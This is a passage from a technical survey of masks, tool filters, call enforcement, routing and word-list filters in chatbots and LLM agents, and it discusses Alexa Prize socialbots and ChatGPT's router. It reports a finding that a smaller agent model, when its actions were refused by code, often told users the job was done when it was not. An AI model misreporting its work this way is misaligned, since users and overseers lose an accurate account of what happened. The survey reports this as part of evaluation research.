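| Network with word meanings and mask | 52.7% | 1.5% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect strict scoring. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the recorded system's reply exactly, and the training and test conversations deliberately came from systems that behaved differently. The recorded system also broke common-sense rules, sometimes telling users that no restaurant matched without having searched the database. A mask that forbids such behaviour can lower the network's imitation score while giving users better service, so a drop of 0.9 points is weak evidence against masks. The gain in the last column is seven conversations in a thousand, which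 is equally weak evidence in their favour.

Williams and colleagues also needed only 200 training conversations, instead of 1,618, to match earlier learned models. The mask explains only part of this reduction, because the reply templates and the name-tracking code also reduced what the network had to learn.

A further test used logs from Microsoft's customer support chatbot, which ran on rules written by support professionals. The researchers looked at two problems, forgotten passwords and inaccessible accounts. Any question could sensibly follow any other, so they saw no obvious mask and wrote no code. They then counted how often each system got further into a conversation than the other before its first mistake. The network overtook the existing rules after about 30 training conversations, even though the researchers had settled doubtful cases in the rules' favour. This is good evidence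 for learning from examples, but the test did not assess masks.

The old rules were still useful for generating training data. The researchers ran them with simulated users who always gave an expected answer, which produced 75 extra conversations about passwords and 325 about accounts. Training on these as well greatly improved the network on account problems, for which it had only 56 real conversations.

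### Masks and trial and error

A mask matters more when a policy learns by trial and error, as in *reinforcement learning*. Williams and colleagues tested this with a simulated phone dialer that had 14 actions. During training, the network sampled actions according to their probabilities, so it sometimes tried unlikely ones. The reward was 0 for a failed conversation and $0.95^{T-1}$ for a successful one, where $T$ is the number of turns the system took. Success in four turns therefore gave a reward of about 0.86, and success in ten gave about 0.63.

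The mask removed impossible actions, such as placing a call before finding a phone number. Training was slower without it, though the paper gives no figures. An untrained network has not learned to avoid impossible actions, and it receives no reward until it happens to complete a call. Attempts wasted on impossible actions delay the first success it can learn from.

Experiments outside conversation support the same conclusion. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compares masks with penalties for invalid actions. Masks kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, whereas agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. Agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully without it.

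Training without a mask can also suppress valid actions. A network uses the same internal features in many situations, so learning that an action is invalid in one can make it less likely in others where it is valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that this suppression can be exponential for situations the agent has not yet visited. In the dialer, learning not to place a call at the start could make the network less likely to place one later.

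The drawback of masking an option is that the policy never learns if it would have worked. MILABOT's priority replies hid their mistakes in a similar way, but masking hides less because the policy still learns about the remaining options.

### Masks generated from a diagram

Software can generate masks from a designer's diagram. *Alquist 2.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) describes a socialbot from Prague that competed in the 2018 Alexa Prize. The bot used a modified Hybrid Code Network for each short stretch of conversation, such as one about a writer's popularity. A designer drew the conversation as a diagram, with example user messages leading from one reply to the next. Software then generated the code for a mask that allowed only the replies directly following the bot's last reply in the diagram. The team could edit this code but rarely did.

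The network only had to choose a continuation that suited the user's message from those the designer had drawn. This helped the team work faster. Four people built 27 topics, whereas five people had built 17 over a longer period the year before. But the policy could not choose a suitable reply elsewhere in the diagram unless the designer had drawn a connection to it.

In conversations about books, the best version chose the right kind of reply, out of 30, on 92.6% of turns. Those conversations came from the previous year's bot, which followed a fixed diagram, so the score mainly shows that the network could learn to reproduce that diagram. Pichl and colleagues did not report results for a version without the mask.

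Their description also contains a trap for programmers. In it, the mask multiplies the network's raw scores before the program turns them into probabilities. Taken literally, this doesn't forbid anything, because a score of 0 becomes $e^0 = 1$. If two allowed replies have scores of −1 and −2, a forbidden reply with a score of 0 gets a probability of about 67% and wins. The program has to multiply after the conversion, as in a Hybrid Code Network, or replace the forbidden scores with minus infinity. (The team's actual code may have done this correctly.)

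### Rules the policy may ignore

A rule can also influence the policy without forbidding anything. *Nudging Neural Conversational Model with Domain Knowledge* (Sungjin Lee, 2018) extended Hybrid Code Networks with rules in ordinary English. Some rules link a user's message to a reply, for example "Actually I want French food" to "Sure, is there anything else to update?" Others link one system reply to the one that usually comes next.

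The program compares meanings instead of looking for exact words. For each rule $i$ it calculates $\mu_i$, how well the rule's condition fits the conversation, and $\nu_{ij}$, how well the rule's suggested reply fits option $j$. The support for that option is

$$\alpha_j = \sum_i \mu_i\,\nu_{ij}$$

The program uses these numbers to blend the options into a single recommendation, which is one of several inputs to the network. Training determines how much weight the recommendation gets.

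Lee wrote between 16 and 20 rules for each of three subjects, in under half an hour per subject. The model then had to pick the right reply from ten:

| Subject | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 52.77% | 71.96% |
| Navigation | 48.62% | 62.69% |
| Scheduling | 58.21% | 66.17% |

With the rules, 100 to 300 training conversations gave about the same accuracy as roughly 800 without them. That is a large gain for half an hour's work, but it depended on a good model of sentence meaning. When Lee replaced a model trained on conversations with one trained on books, the weather score fell back to 52.77% even with the rules.

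Advice of this kind suits rules that are usually right. For example, a program usually shouldn't ask for something the user has already said, but it may have misheard and need to ask again. Advice doesn't suit a rule that must always hold, such as a bank's rule against showing an account before the customer logs in. The network might follow the advice in every test and then ignore it for an unusual message, whereas a mask would enforce the rule as long as the record of who has logged in is correct.

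### When there is no list of options

A mask marks each possible action with a 1 or a 0, so it needs a list of those actions. In the restaurant test with real conversations, the network had 58 to choose from. A language model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible replies, which is too many to mark individually.

The only ready-made list of options is the vocabulary, and bans on particular words act on it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how code can check, before each step, which tokens could validly come next and set the probability of all others to zero. This can guarantee that a command has the right form, but it generally can't keep a model from giving bad advice, because bad advice may consist entirely of acceptable tokens.

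A language model that works as an *agent* also chooses from a list of tools, which are named functions for jobs such as searching a calendar or refunding an order. Code can limit which tools the model may use.

### Choosing which tools a model sees

The simplest way to remove a tool is to leave it out of the model's instructions. *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested this with seven models and up to 250 tools. An earlier experiment, *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), used four models and 100 tools.

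Suppose a user wants to move a dentist appointment to 4 pm. The tool that updates an appointment needs an ID number, which only the search tool can supply. A filter based on shared words may also offer tools for creating or deleting appointments. A filter that checks requirements offers every tool that could run now, even those that don't help. The strictest filter works out the shortest route to the goal and offers only the next tool on it, first search and then update.

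| Tools the model could see | Tasks completed, *ToolMenuBench* | Tasks completed, *ToolChoiceConfusion* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.1% | 83% |
| The 5 sharing most words with the task | 22.1% | 61% |
| The 10 sharing most words with the task | 22.4% | 72% |
| Those whose requirements were met | 24.0% | 65% |
| Those on a route to the goal | 24.0% | 99% |
| Only the next one needed | 85.7% | 99% |

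Filtering tools by shared words did worse than not filtering in both experiments. The strictest filter's success is less impressive than it looks, because it left the model about one tool per step on average. Code had already planned the task, so this filter was closer to an override than to a mask. The two figures for the filter that kept tools "on a route to the goal" differ so much partly because it left about 26 tools in *ToolMenuBench* and only 1.9 in the other experiment.

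Both experiments used artificial tools, and the code always had an exact record of the goal and the progress towards it. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that the method is less suited to open-ended or creative requests, which have no such goal. If the filter found no route, the model had no tools to choose from and the task failed. Babu and Iyer suggest that a real product could ask the user for clarification instead.

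### When the right choice is no tool

A mask over tool names should also include the option of using none of them. Otherwise, a model that gets a legal question may have to call a weather service. Even with that option, a mask can make small models more likely to call a tool when none is suitable. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave small models ten tools and the choice "None". For the smallest model, working in English with one-line answers, the mask raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%, but when no tool was suitable, correct refusals fell from 59.0% to 35.5%.

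*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Restricting the output to valid tool names raised one model's accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another benchmark, it lowered a different model's reliability from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it led the model to name a tool when none was appropriate.

The formula for the mask may explain why this happens. If the mask removes a share $r$ of the probability, it multiplies every remaining probability by $1/(1-r)$. Removing half the probability doubles the rest, while removing 98% multiplies the rest by 50, so options at 0.015 and 0.005 become 0.75 and 0.25. An option that had a very low probability under the model then becomes the clear favourite. In Janghoon Lee's data, the harm had no visible relation to the removed share when that share was below about 48%, but rose steeply above that level.

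### Checking a tool call before it runs

Some rules depend on the details of a call. For example, a shop's agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A row of ones and zeros is impractical here because it would need a separate entry for every order number.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks each tool call as the model writes it. A developer states the rules in a small formal language. If a call would break a rule, the program goes back and has the model generate a different call. For commercial models that don't provide all their token probabilities, it requests a new call. In simulated shop and airline service, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100%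 follows from the design and covers only the rules somebody wrote. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared enforcing task state in code with weaker ways of using it. Their agents carried out projects in which users asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. Without step-by-step reasoning, a large open model completed 38% of projects correctly from the conversation alone. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, an explicit instruction on each turn raised it to 84%, and code that also refused forbidden actions raised it to 98%. The gain from 84% to 98% is uncertain because the main scoring counted an order code as an action even when the agent quoted it while declining. Under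 a more lenient scoring, the difference between instructing and enforcing was no longer significant for this model.

The code in this experiment refuses an action after the model has proposed it, so the model may tell the user that the job is done when it isn't. A mask avoids this problem. With a smaller model, 70 of 86 refused actions came with a reply that read as if the work had been completed. Telling the model about the refusal in the same turn solved this. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that similarly tells the model which rule the action broke and which fact it conflicts with, so that the model can change its plan.

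Enforcement worked best when code could apply the rules using recorded facts alone. On an airline benchmark, it raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but it didn't help a smaller model that rarely broke the rules anyway. Enforcement was less reliable when the code first had to interpret what the user meant. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the users' requests, the component that matched requests to project steps made errors on about 2.4% of turns, or roughly once per project, and success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%.

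On a benchmark that tests whether a model notices when a planned task is due, enforcing such a judgement in code lowered the smaller model's success rate from 63% to 55%. The code rejected about 22 of the model's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

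## Sending a message to a specialist module

Some chatbots are built from *specialist modules*, each of which handles one kind of message, such as questions about films or signs of distress. *Routing* decides which module or model handles a message. These chatbots have to work out what the user meant on almost every turn, and rules that depend on what the user meant are less reliable than rules that depend on recorded facts.

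### Three ways to choose a module

Suppose a chatbot has modules for films, music and pets, and is discussing films with a user. "The songs in that film made me cry" fits two modules, "I've taken up juggling" fits none, and "Hang on, my dog needs to go out" changes the subject.

A keyword router gives each module a word list. The message about songs matches both the film list and the music list, so the builder has to rank the modules in a fixed order, and the higher-ranked module gets every such message, whatever it is mainly about. The message about juggling matches no list and goes to a fallback, a module that can say something about anything. The message about the dog goes to the pets module, but so does "Dog Day Afternoon is my favourite", even though it is about a film. A plain "yes" matches no list, so the router also needs a rule for staying with the current module.

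A trained classifier instead estimates the probability of each topic. For the message about songs, it might give films 0.48 and music 0.45, and the program would pick films even though the difference means very little. The builder could have the chatbot ask the user when the top two scores are this close. The probabilities of the known topics add up to 1, so a message about juggling will be assigned to one of them unless the builder sets a minimum score or trains the classifier on an "other" category. The classifier can also use earlier turns, which helps it interpret "yes" but may make it slower to switch topics when the user moves on to the dog.

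In the third method, every module proposes a candidate reply, and a *ranker*, a model or formula that scores replies, picks one. MILABOT's learned policy worked this way when there was no priority reply. For the message about songs, the ranker can compare an actual reply about the film with one about the music. For the message about juggling, it picks the best candidate available, which may still be poor. It follows the change of subject only if it scores the pets module's reply above another film fact. This method also takes the most computation because every module runs on every turn, and the user has to wait for the slowest one.

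### Requests and passing mentions

University teams in the Alexa Prize contests mixed these methods, and several used hand-written patterns to detect explicit requests for a topic. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford socialbot that came second of nine in the fourth contest. Its regular expressions recognised requests such as "can we talk about minecraft", including requests combined with a refusal, such as "I don't want to talk about movies any more, let's chat about you". Chi and colleagues report extremely high precision but give no figure, and precision does not measure how many requests the patterns missed.

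Without such a request, the module that had replied last normally kept the turn. All the modules ran in parallel and gave their replies a priority, so another module could take over with a higher one. The team rarely used this because it made conversations choppy, so Chirpy produced many candidate replies that seldom competed. Another drawback of staying with the same module is that if the film module wrongly gets one message, it will probably keep getting messages until the user asks for something else.

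Gunrock 2.0, a chatbot from the University of California, Davis, ranked the signals it detected (Liang, Chau and colleagues, *Gunrock 2.0*, 2020). It dealt first with practical problems, such as a sentence that the speech recogniser had cut short. Outright requests such as "let's talk about movies" came next, and the system switched modules immediately in response. Topics that the user had only mentioned came last.

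Gunrock first searched for these mentions using a database of earlier messages that people had labelled by topic. If that failed, it used a trained topic model and two knowledge graphs, which are large databases of things and their categories. This second step often mistook ordinary phrases for the titles of films, books or songs, so the team stopped using detected titles to decide which module should receive a message.

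When a user mentioned the coronavirus in passing while discussing something else, the current module asked whether they wanted to talk about it, and the news module took over only if they said yes. Asking takes up a turn, but it lets a user who isn't interested say no and avoid an unwanted conversation.

Gunrock asked users open questions, such as "What do you like to do for fun?", and also proposed topics directly. Its ratings suggest that a "yes" to a proposed topic is easier to handle than a topic in the user's own words. The table gives average ratings for six of the eleven modules that Liang and colleagues compared.

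| Module | Entered after an open question | Entered after a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| News | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| Food | 3.87 | 4.24 |
| Books | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| Films | 4.05 | 4.09 |
| Games | 4.22 | 4.13 |
| Fashion | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Proposals did better in eight of the eleven. The researchers attribute this to the food module having to identify baking after "i like baking" and find a suitable place in its prepared conversation, if there is one. This is plausible, but Gunrock began with an open question and usually made proposals later, after some dissatisfied users had left. The gap may therefore overstate how hard it is to route free text.

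### When a message fits two modules, or none

A word such as "Swift" can mean a bird, a singer or a programming language. Chirpy used a trained model to estimate the probability of each meaning and dropped any below 0.5. When it had just asked for the user's favourite film, it gave priority to meanings that were films.

The 2018 version of Alana, Heriot-Watt University's socialbot, could ask the user to clarify an ambiguous name. *Alana v2*, by Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, includes a conversation in which a developer brings up Tom Hardy and Alana asks whether this means the actor or the novelist Thomas Hardy. But Alana could recognise only one intention per message, which the team says often led to inappropriate replies when a message contained two.

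Gunrock used a rule to choose a topic when a message mentioned several and the current module had finished or was unsure. It stayed with the current topic if that was among them, and otherwise proposed the one ranked highest on a list that depended on the user's gender, which it guessed from their first name. When an answer to an open question contained several topics, Gunrock also saved them for later. Chirpy did something similar, returning to earlier topics with lines such as "You mentioned cats earlier".

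Audrey, the University of Michigan's entry to the third contest, linked phrases in a message to known entities, so a mention of "Avatar" started the film module. In many topics, it used the conversation so far to narrow the search from thousands of prepared replies to tens, then chose among them using a weighted mix of shared keywords and similarity of meaning. If none was suitable, a neural generator wrote the reply.

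In *Audrey*, Hong, Liang and colleagues (2020) looked for links between these components and the ratings of 16,404 conversations. Each extra turn was associated with a rating 0.055 points higher for the pets module and 0.039 points higher for the fitness module, but 0.006 points lower for Amazon's neural generator. They conclude that neural generators were not yet ready to carry a long conversation.

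That may have been true in 2020, but the analysis is weak evidence for it. All the factors together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings. A fallback also gets the messages nothing else could handle, so it would probably have low ratings even if it wrote good replies. Gunrock's figures have the same problem. Its module for looking up unfamiliar topics averaged 3.75, compared with 4.02 across all modules.

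Chirpy limited how much it relied on freely generated text. One module could discuss any of about 172,000 Wikipedia subjects, using facts from the web and sentences whose gaps a model filled in. Another let a neural model chat freely, but the team ended these chats after five turns because the quality fell quickly.

### What Alana's components contributed

In 2018, Alana ranked its modules in a fixed priority list. Abuse came first, followed by facts and jokes, weather, and questions about Alana's personality. Ontologies (networks of linked facts about films, music and books), Reddit comments, news, Wikipedia and Evi came after these. A module could lock the conversation, for example to finish a news story. Below the list were two fallbacks, including a template bot named Eliza after Weizenbaum's program.

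An *ablation* measures what a component contributes by removing it. The team switched off Persona, the module for personality questions, then Eliza, then both, for about a week each:

| Switched off | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,269 | 3.56 |
| Persona | 5,632 | 3.51 |
| Eliza | 6,388 | 3.45 |
| Both | 5,301 | 3.41 |

The top row is a poor baseline because it is the average from the end of the previous year's contest. Alana averaged 3.4 across the 2018 semi-finals, even though the team had added several features. A change in users or conditions could therefore account for the whole drop from 3.56 to 3.41.

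Comparing only the three later rows avoids relying on the old baseline, but week-to-week changes could still affect the result. Removing Eliza lowered the rating by 0.10 when Persona was off, while removing Persona lowered it by 0.04 when Eliza was off. So Eliza probably mattered more, although it replied only when no module on the list could. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that Eliza made up for Persona's absence. If so, removing Persona should lower the rating more when Eliza is also missing, but the drop was 0.04 without Eliza and 0.05 with it.

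Both components used hand-written templates, so the ablation is modest evidence for hand-written replies. It provides little evidence about hand-written routing, because the priority list stayed in place throughout. When a module was off, the chatbot used the reply from the next module that had one.

The evidence for the other components comes from comparing conversations with and without their replies. In one week of August, conversations with replies from the ontology module scored 0.32 points higher on average. On one day, 200 conversations with Reddit comments averaged 3.52, and 147 without them averaged 3.21. These gaps are larger than those in the ablation, but a user who leaves after two turns has little chance of seeing a reply from either module, so some of the difference must come from which users stayed longer.

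The team also added a learned classifier after the routing step to check whether a Wikipedia reply suited the conversation. It was right about 88% of the time on held-out examples. Such a check can stop a misrouted reply that a priority list alone would send to the user.

### The objection to choosing a module first

The Stevens Institute of Technology team that entered the 2023 contest with a rule-free main design thought routing itself was the problem. A topic classifier may choose the wrong label, or an unfamiliar word may mislead it, and the message then goes to the wrong module. Lins, Reddy and colleagues argue in *From Hybrid Dialogers to Neural Responders* that this error carries over into later steps and makes the conversation worse.

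A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the probability that the router picks the right module, $r$ the chance of a good reply from the right module, and $w$ the chance of a good reply from a wrong one. The share of good replies is

$$g = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

Suppose the right module gives a good reply with probability $r = 0.8$ and a wrong module does so with probability $w = 0.2$. A router that always picks the right module gets good replies 80% of the time, and one that picks it 90% of the time gets them 74% of the time. In a design like Chirpy's, where the module that replied last keeps control of the conversation, a routing mistake can also spoil later replies.

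The team let all the neural generators reply and had a ranker choose. But the first ranker they used gave poor results in about 30% of cases. If that meant picking the wrong module's reply 30% of the time, the formula would give only 62% good replies. Ranking and routing errors aren't quite equivalent, since a second-best reply may be acceptable, but removing the router only helps if the ranker does better than the router did. The team then tried another ranker, which considers up to five earlier turns, but reports no error rate for it.

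Running everything also took time. One of their generators, BlenderBot 2, averaged 2.5 seconds. A router could have skipped it when a faster module was enough.

Lins and colleagues trained BlenderBot 1, another generator, on conversations produced by OpenAI's models. Its share of correctly predicted tokens rose from 57% to 70.7% on similar conversations but fell from 57.3% to 39.3% on an established small-talk dataset. These are the team's main figures, and they don't test the objection, because the generator could have served equally well behind a router. The team reports no comparison with a version that used routing or rules.

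Their argument also doesn't show that rules cause the harm. Their main example of a faulty router is a topic classifier, which is a trained model. A keyword list and a classifier both choose a module before there are any replies to compare. The team also kept a router of this kind in its own chatbot. A topic classifier and a list of prohibited words checked each message first, and if either flagged it, the chatbot replied with a prompt to change the subject. If the classifier mistook a question about the film *Wall Street* for one about finance, no generator would run and the ranker could not correct the mistake.

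To separate the two explanations, someone would need to compare four versions of a chatbot, in which the method of choosing is either hand-written or learned and is applied either before or after the modules reply. Alana's 2017 test compared hand-written and learned methods only after the modules had replied, and found almost no difference. The papers on Gunrock, Chirpy and Audrey don't report the other comparisons.

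A topic label can also help later steps. Audrey's team tested how much of the conversation to give its neural generator, comparing all the earlier turns on the current topic with the last five turns. The first version averaged 3.31 and the second 3.20, a statistically significant difference. Knowing where the current topic began therefore seems to have helped the generator, although the first version's conversations were shorter, at 208 seconds instead of 243. This suggests a compromise of using the topic label to inform the generator but not to decide which generator replies.

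It is also hard to find a reliable signal for training rankers. Alana's team found that ratings had almost no relation to the length of a conversation or to users' remarks about it, so they trained a ranker on length instead. With enough data, it distinguished replies that users had praised from random ones better than a ranker trained on ratings did. But longer conversations also had more negative remarks (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.67 for positive ones), so a ranker trained on length might learn to prolong conversations that annoy people. The team had not yet used the length-trained ranker with the public.

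### Routing between language models

A language model can discuss almost any subject, so current chatbots have less need for a film module. Products now route messages mainly to save money and time, or to handle sensitive messages more carefully.

*Fictional Worlds, Real Connections* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of a chatbot that answered some messages without using the large model. The chatbot played Catherine, a fictional hacker who talked to players of a computer game on the chat platform Discord. The program compared each message with a list of keywords, using a model that turns text into an *embedding*, a row of numbers that represents its meaning. If a message was a close match, such as a request for information about the villainous company in the story, the program sent a prepared reply. It sent all other messages to GPT-3. This was meant to save time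 and money on basic questions, but the team gives no figures for the savings or for wrong matches.

The savings depend on how often the router chooses the expensive model. If it does so for a share $p$ of messages, the average cost is

$$C = c_{\text{router}} + p\,c_{\text{large}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{small}}$$

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per message, the large one costs 10, and a fifth of messages need the large one. With a word list, which costs almost nothing to run, the average cost per message is 2.8 units. An embedding router that costs 0.05 units raises this to 2.85, and using the small model as the router raises it to 3.8. All three are much cheaper than always using the large model. The difference in delay between routers may matter more, because the reply can't start until the router has finished.

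The slower, more expensive methods tend to be more accurate. "I can't see the point any more" may be a sign of distress, but a word rule can miss it because it contains no alarming word. An embedding router can recognise it if the examples include something similar. A language model can also take into account that the user has been complaining about a pointless meeting, but it takes longer and costs more.

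ChatGPT has used routing for both harder questions and sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) describes a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company planned to send some messages with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It reported that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

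Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from users. He said that the system routed each message separately, that it switched away from the default model only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notice of the switch.

Routing each message separately works well when a user mentions a bad day and then asks for a recipe, because the default model can provide the recipe. It works less well when distress builds up gradually, unless the router also considers earlier messages. In an account of later safety updates, OpenAI describes work on recognising risk that emerges over time and on distinguishing rare cases from hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day.

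When distress is this rare, even a good router may send the specialist module more harmless messages than distressed ones, for the same reason that a word list can flag mostly harmless messages. This would be intolerable if the system blocked the harmless messages, but a routed message still gets an answer, though perhaps a slower or more cautious one than the user wanted. Builders can therefore accept more false positives from a router than from a filter.

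By October 2025 the router was in use for sensitive messages. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also announced a new destination for these messages when the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to the default model on 3 October reduced the replies that fell short of the company's standards for such conversations by 65–80%. This raises $w$ in the formula for good replies. If the default model handles distress well, less harm results when the router misses a message.

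On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically routing harder questions to reasoning models for users of its free and Go plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*. These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning themselves. OpenAI said the change gave users more choice. The Decoder said the likely reason was delay, since reasoning models can take minutes and most people don't want to wait.

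In February 2026, ChatGPT's router still chose the fast model when a question didn't need reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company removed GPT-4o and both the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT that same month. The reasoning model that OpenAI had named in 2025 as a destination for messages from people in distress is therefore no longer available in ChatGPT, and it is unclear how ChatGPT routes those messages in late 2026.

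## What a word list catches and what it misses

A lexical rule has to find its words in a text before it can send a priority reply, mask an option or route a message. Many of its mistakes come from how the program searches for those words, regardless of which words are on the list.

### Finding a word in a text

The simplest method looks for a string of letters anywhere in the text. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts, because the second to fifth letters of its name spell a swear word. People still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem. Filters that replace the offending letters instead of blocking the text have turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

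A program can avoid this by splitting the text into words and comparing whole words with the list. But then an entry for "ass" no longer matches "asses". The builder can list every form, or have the program reduce each word to its dictionary form first. Suppose the list contains only "ass":

| Text | Letters anywhere | Whole words | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A classic album" | Match | No match | No match |
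| "They behaved like asses" | Match | No match | Match |
| "The ass carried the hay" | Match | Match | Match |

None of these methods helps with the donkey example, because the message does contain the listed word. Reducing words to their dictionary forms also creates new false positives. "Shooting stars" becomes "shoot star", so a list that contains only "shoot" now matches a message about meteors.

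Phrases are more precise than single words. An entry for "shut up" doesn't match "shut the door", but it also misses "shut the hell up". If the builder allows up to two words in the gap, the rule catches that insult, but it also catches the harmless "don't shut the cat up in the shed". A phrase such as "time to kill" can also serve as an exception to an entry for "kill", but only if the program checks for exceptions before single words.

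Some word-matching methods depend on the language. Written Mandarin has no spaces between words, so a program can't split it into words as easily as English. Arabic attaches "and" and "the" to the following word, so a whole-word search can miss a listed word. People also write Hindi in Latin letters, which a list in the Devanagari script won't match.

Speech recognition adds another source of error. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the first Alexa Prize, in which Amazon gave the socialbots text from its speech recogniser but not the user's voice. If the recogniser transcribed a word wrongly, a word list could react to a swear word the user hadn't said or miss one they had.

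Amazon gave the teams several possible transcripts of each message, with a confidence score for every word. Suppose a user says "I love the beach" and one of the less likely transcripts has a swear word in place of "beach". A rule that checks every transcript will flag this message. A rule that checks only the most likely transcript will let it through, but will also miss some real swearing. Requiring a minimum confidence score for the swear word is a compromise. The speech recogniser also changed during the contest, making about a third fewer word errors by the end, so the same list could flag different messages from one month to the next.

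### Broad lists and careful lists

Amazon's organisers wanted to detect six kinds of unsuitable reply: profane, sexual, racially offensive, hateful, insulting and violent. They tried lists and patterns, and found that broad lists had poor precision while carefully chosen lists had poor recall. They give no figures for this, but invented ones show how it happens. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 messages are offensive:

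| List | Messages flagged | Offensive messages among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | 18 | 18% | 90% |
| Carefully chosen | 8 | 7 | 88% | 35% |

The broad list includes words such as "kill" and "stupid", which people mostly use harmlessly. The narrower list has only words that are nearly always offensive, so it misses rude messages that don't contain them.

The organisers also trained classifiers on words and short phrases from labelled examples. Their best results, which they call accuracy, were:

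| Kind of text | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Over 97% | 90% |
| Racially offensive | 96% | 70% |
| Insulting | 93% | 40% |

The recall column is more informative than the accuracy column. If "accuracy" means the share of all decisions that were right, a classifier could score well by flagging almost nothing, since most texts are harmless. Recall probably falls because some kinds of offence depend less on particular words than profanity, which is almost a matter of vocabulary, while an insult can be made from any words.

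These classifiers are old and simple by current standards. Ram and colleagues also don't report how the lists did on the same texts, so their figures don't measure how much better the classifiers were.

### Harmless texts with listed words

The most common cause of a false positive is a word with more than one meaning. In 2004, British school computers blocked emails about the pantomime *Dick Whittington*. In 2018, Google hastily changed its shopping search to hide weapons, and for a time it also hid glue guns and burgundy wine.

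Sometimes the word has its offensive meaning, but the user is quoting someone else. "My brother called me an idiot" contains an insult, but the user is its target. A chatbot that replies with a warning about bad language treats the victim as the offender. A rule could look for "called me" before the insult, but people report insults in many other ways.

A speaker may also belong to the group that a word was once used to insult. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) quotes two sentences from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors: "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." Both contain "queer", so a word list must flag both or neither. All four learned systems in the original HateCheck study did badly here too, classifying most of the harmless reclaimed uses as hateful, though they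 handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

The right answer is hard to determine in many of these cases. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked 21 people from the communities concerned to label 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, agreement within each community was only 0.06 to 0.21. Interviews suggested that participants' personal histories explained some of the differences.

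Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then tested eight language models and safety classifiers on the same posts. Agreement with the majority of the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a similar scale, and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One classifier, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. These results are poor, but the majority was often narrow, so no system could have agreed with it closely. WildGuard's makers also designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts.

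### Harmful texts without listed words

A word list would miss the insult "People like you should leave the talking to the clever ones" because it contains only ordinary words. Adding "clever" to the list would catch it, but would also block every compliment that uses the word.

Some texts are harmful only because of who sends or receives them. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from a sibling planning a surprise party or from an adult stranger grooming a child. Alana, the Heriot-Watt socialbot, once read out a news article that said Santa Claus was definitely dead. Dinan and colleagues count this as harmful content for children, but there would be no good reason to put "Santa" on a profanity list.

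A reply such as "Yes, I agree" can also be offensive only because of the message before it, as in the class of failures named after ELIZA. If a user says that women complain too much at work and the chatbot agrees, checking both messages against a word list won't catch the problem when neither contains a listed word. The program has to judge the two messages together to recognize agreement with a prejudice, which a word list can't do.

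A word list can miss a dangerous reply because every word in it is harmless. Dinan and colleagues reprint a test in which a participant told Siri about taking a strong painkiller and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri answered that it had set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then.

Finally, people disguise words, for example by replacing letters with asterisks, either to get past a filter or to be polite. A list catches only the spellings it contains, and looser patterns catch more innocent words. Hotmail once rejected a man's surname, Cockburn, and initially advised him to spell it with a zero, which the filter would have accepted.

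### Making the list longer

Sabadin and colleagues tested HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than 50 languages, on the two kinds of text that are hardest for a word list. The first was harmless text that resembled hate speech, for example because it mentioned a minority or quoted an insult. The second was hateful text that contained no slurs, swearing or open insults.

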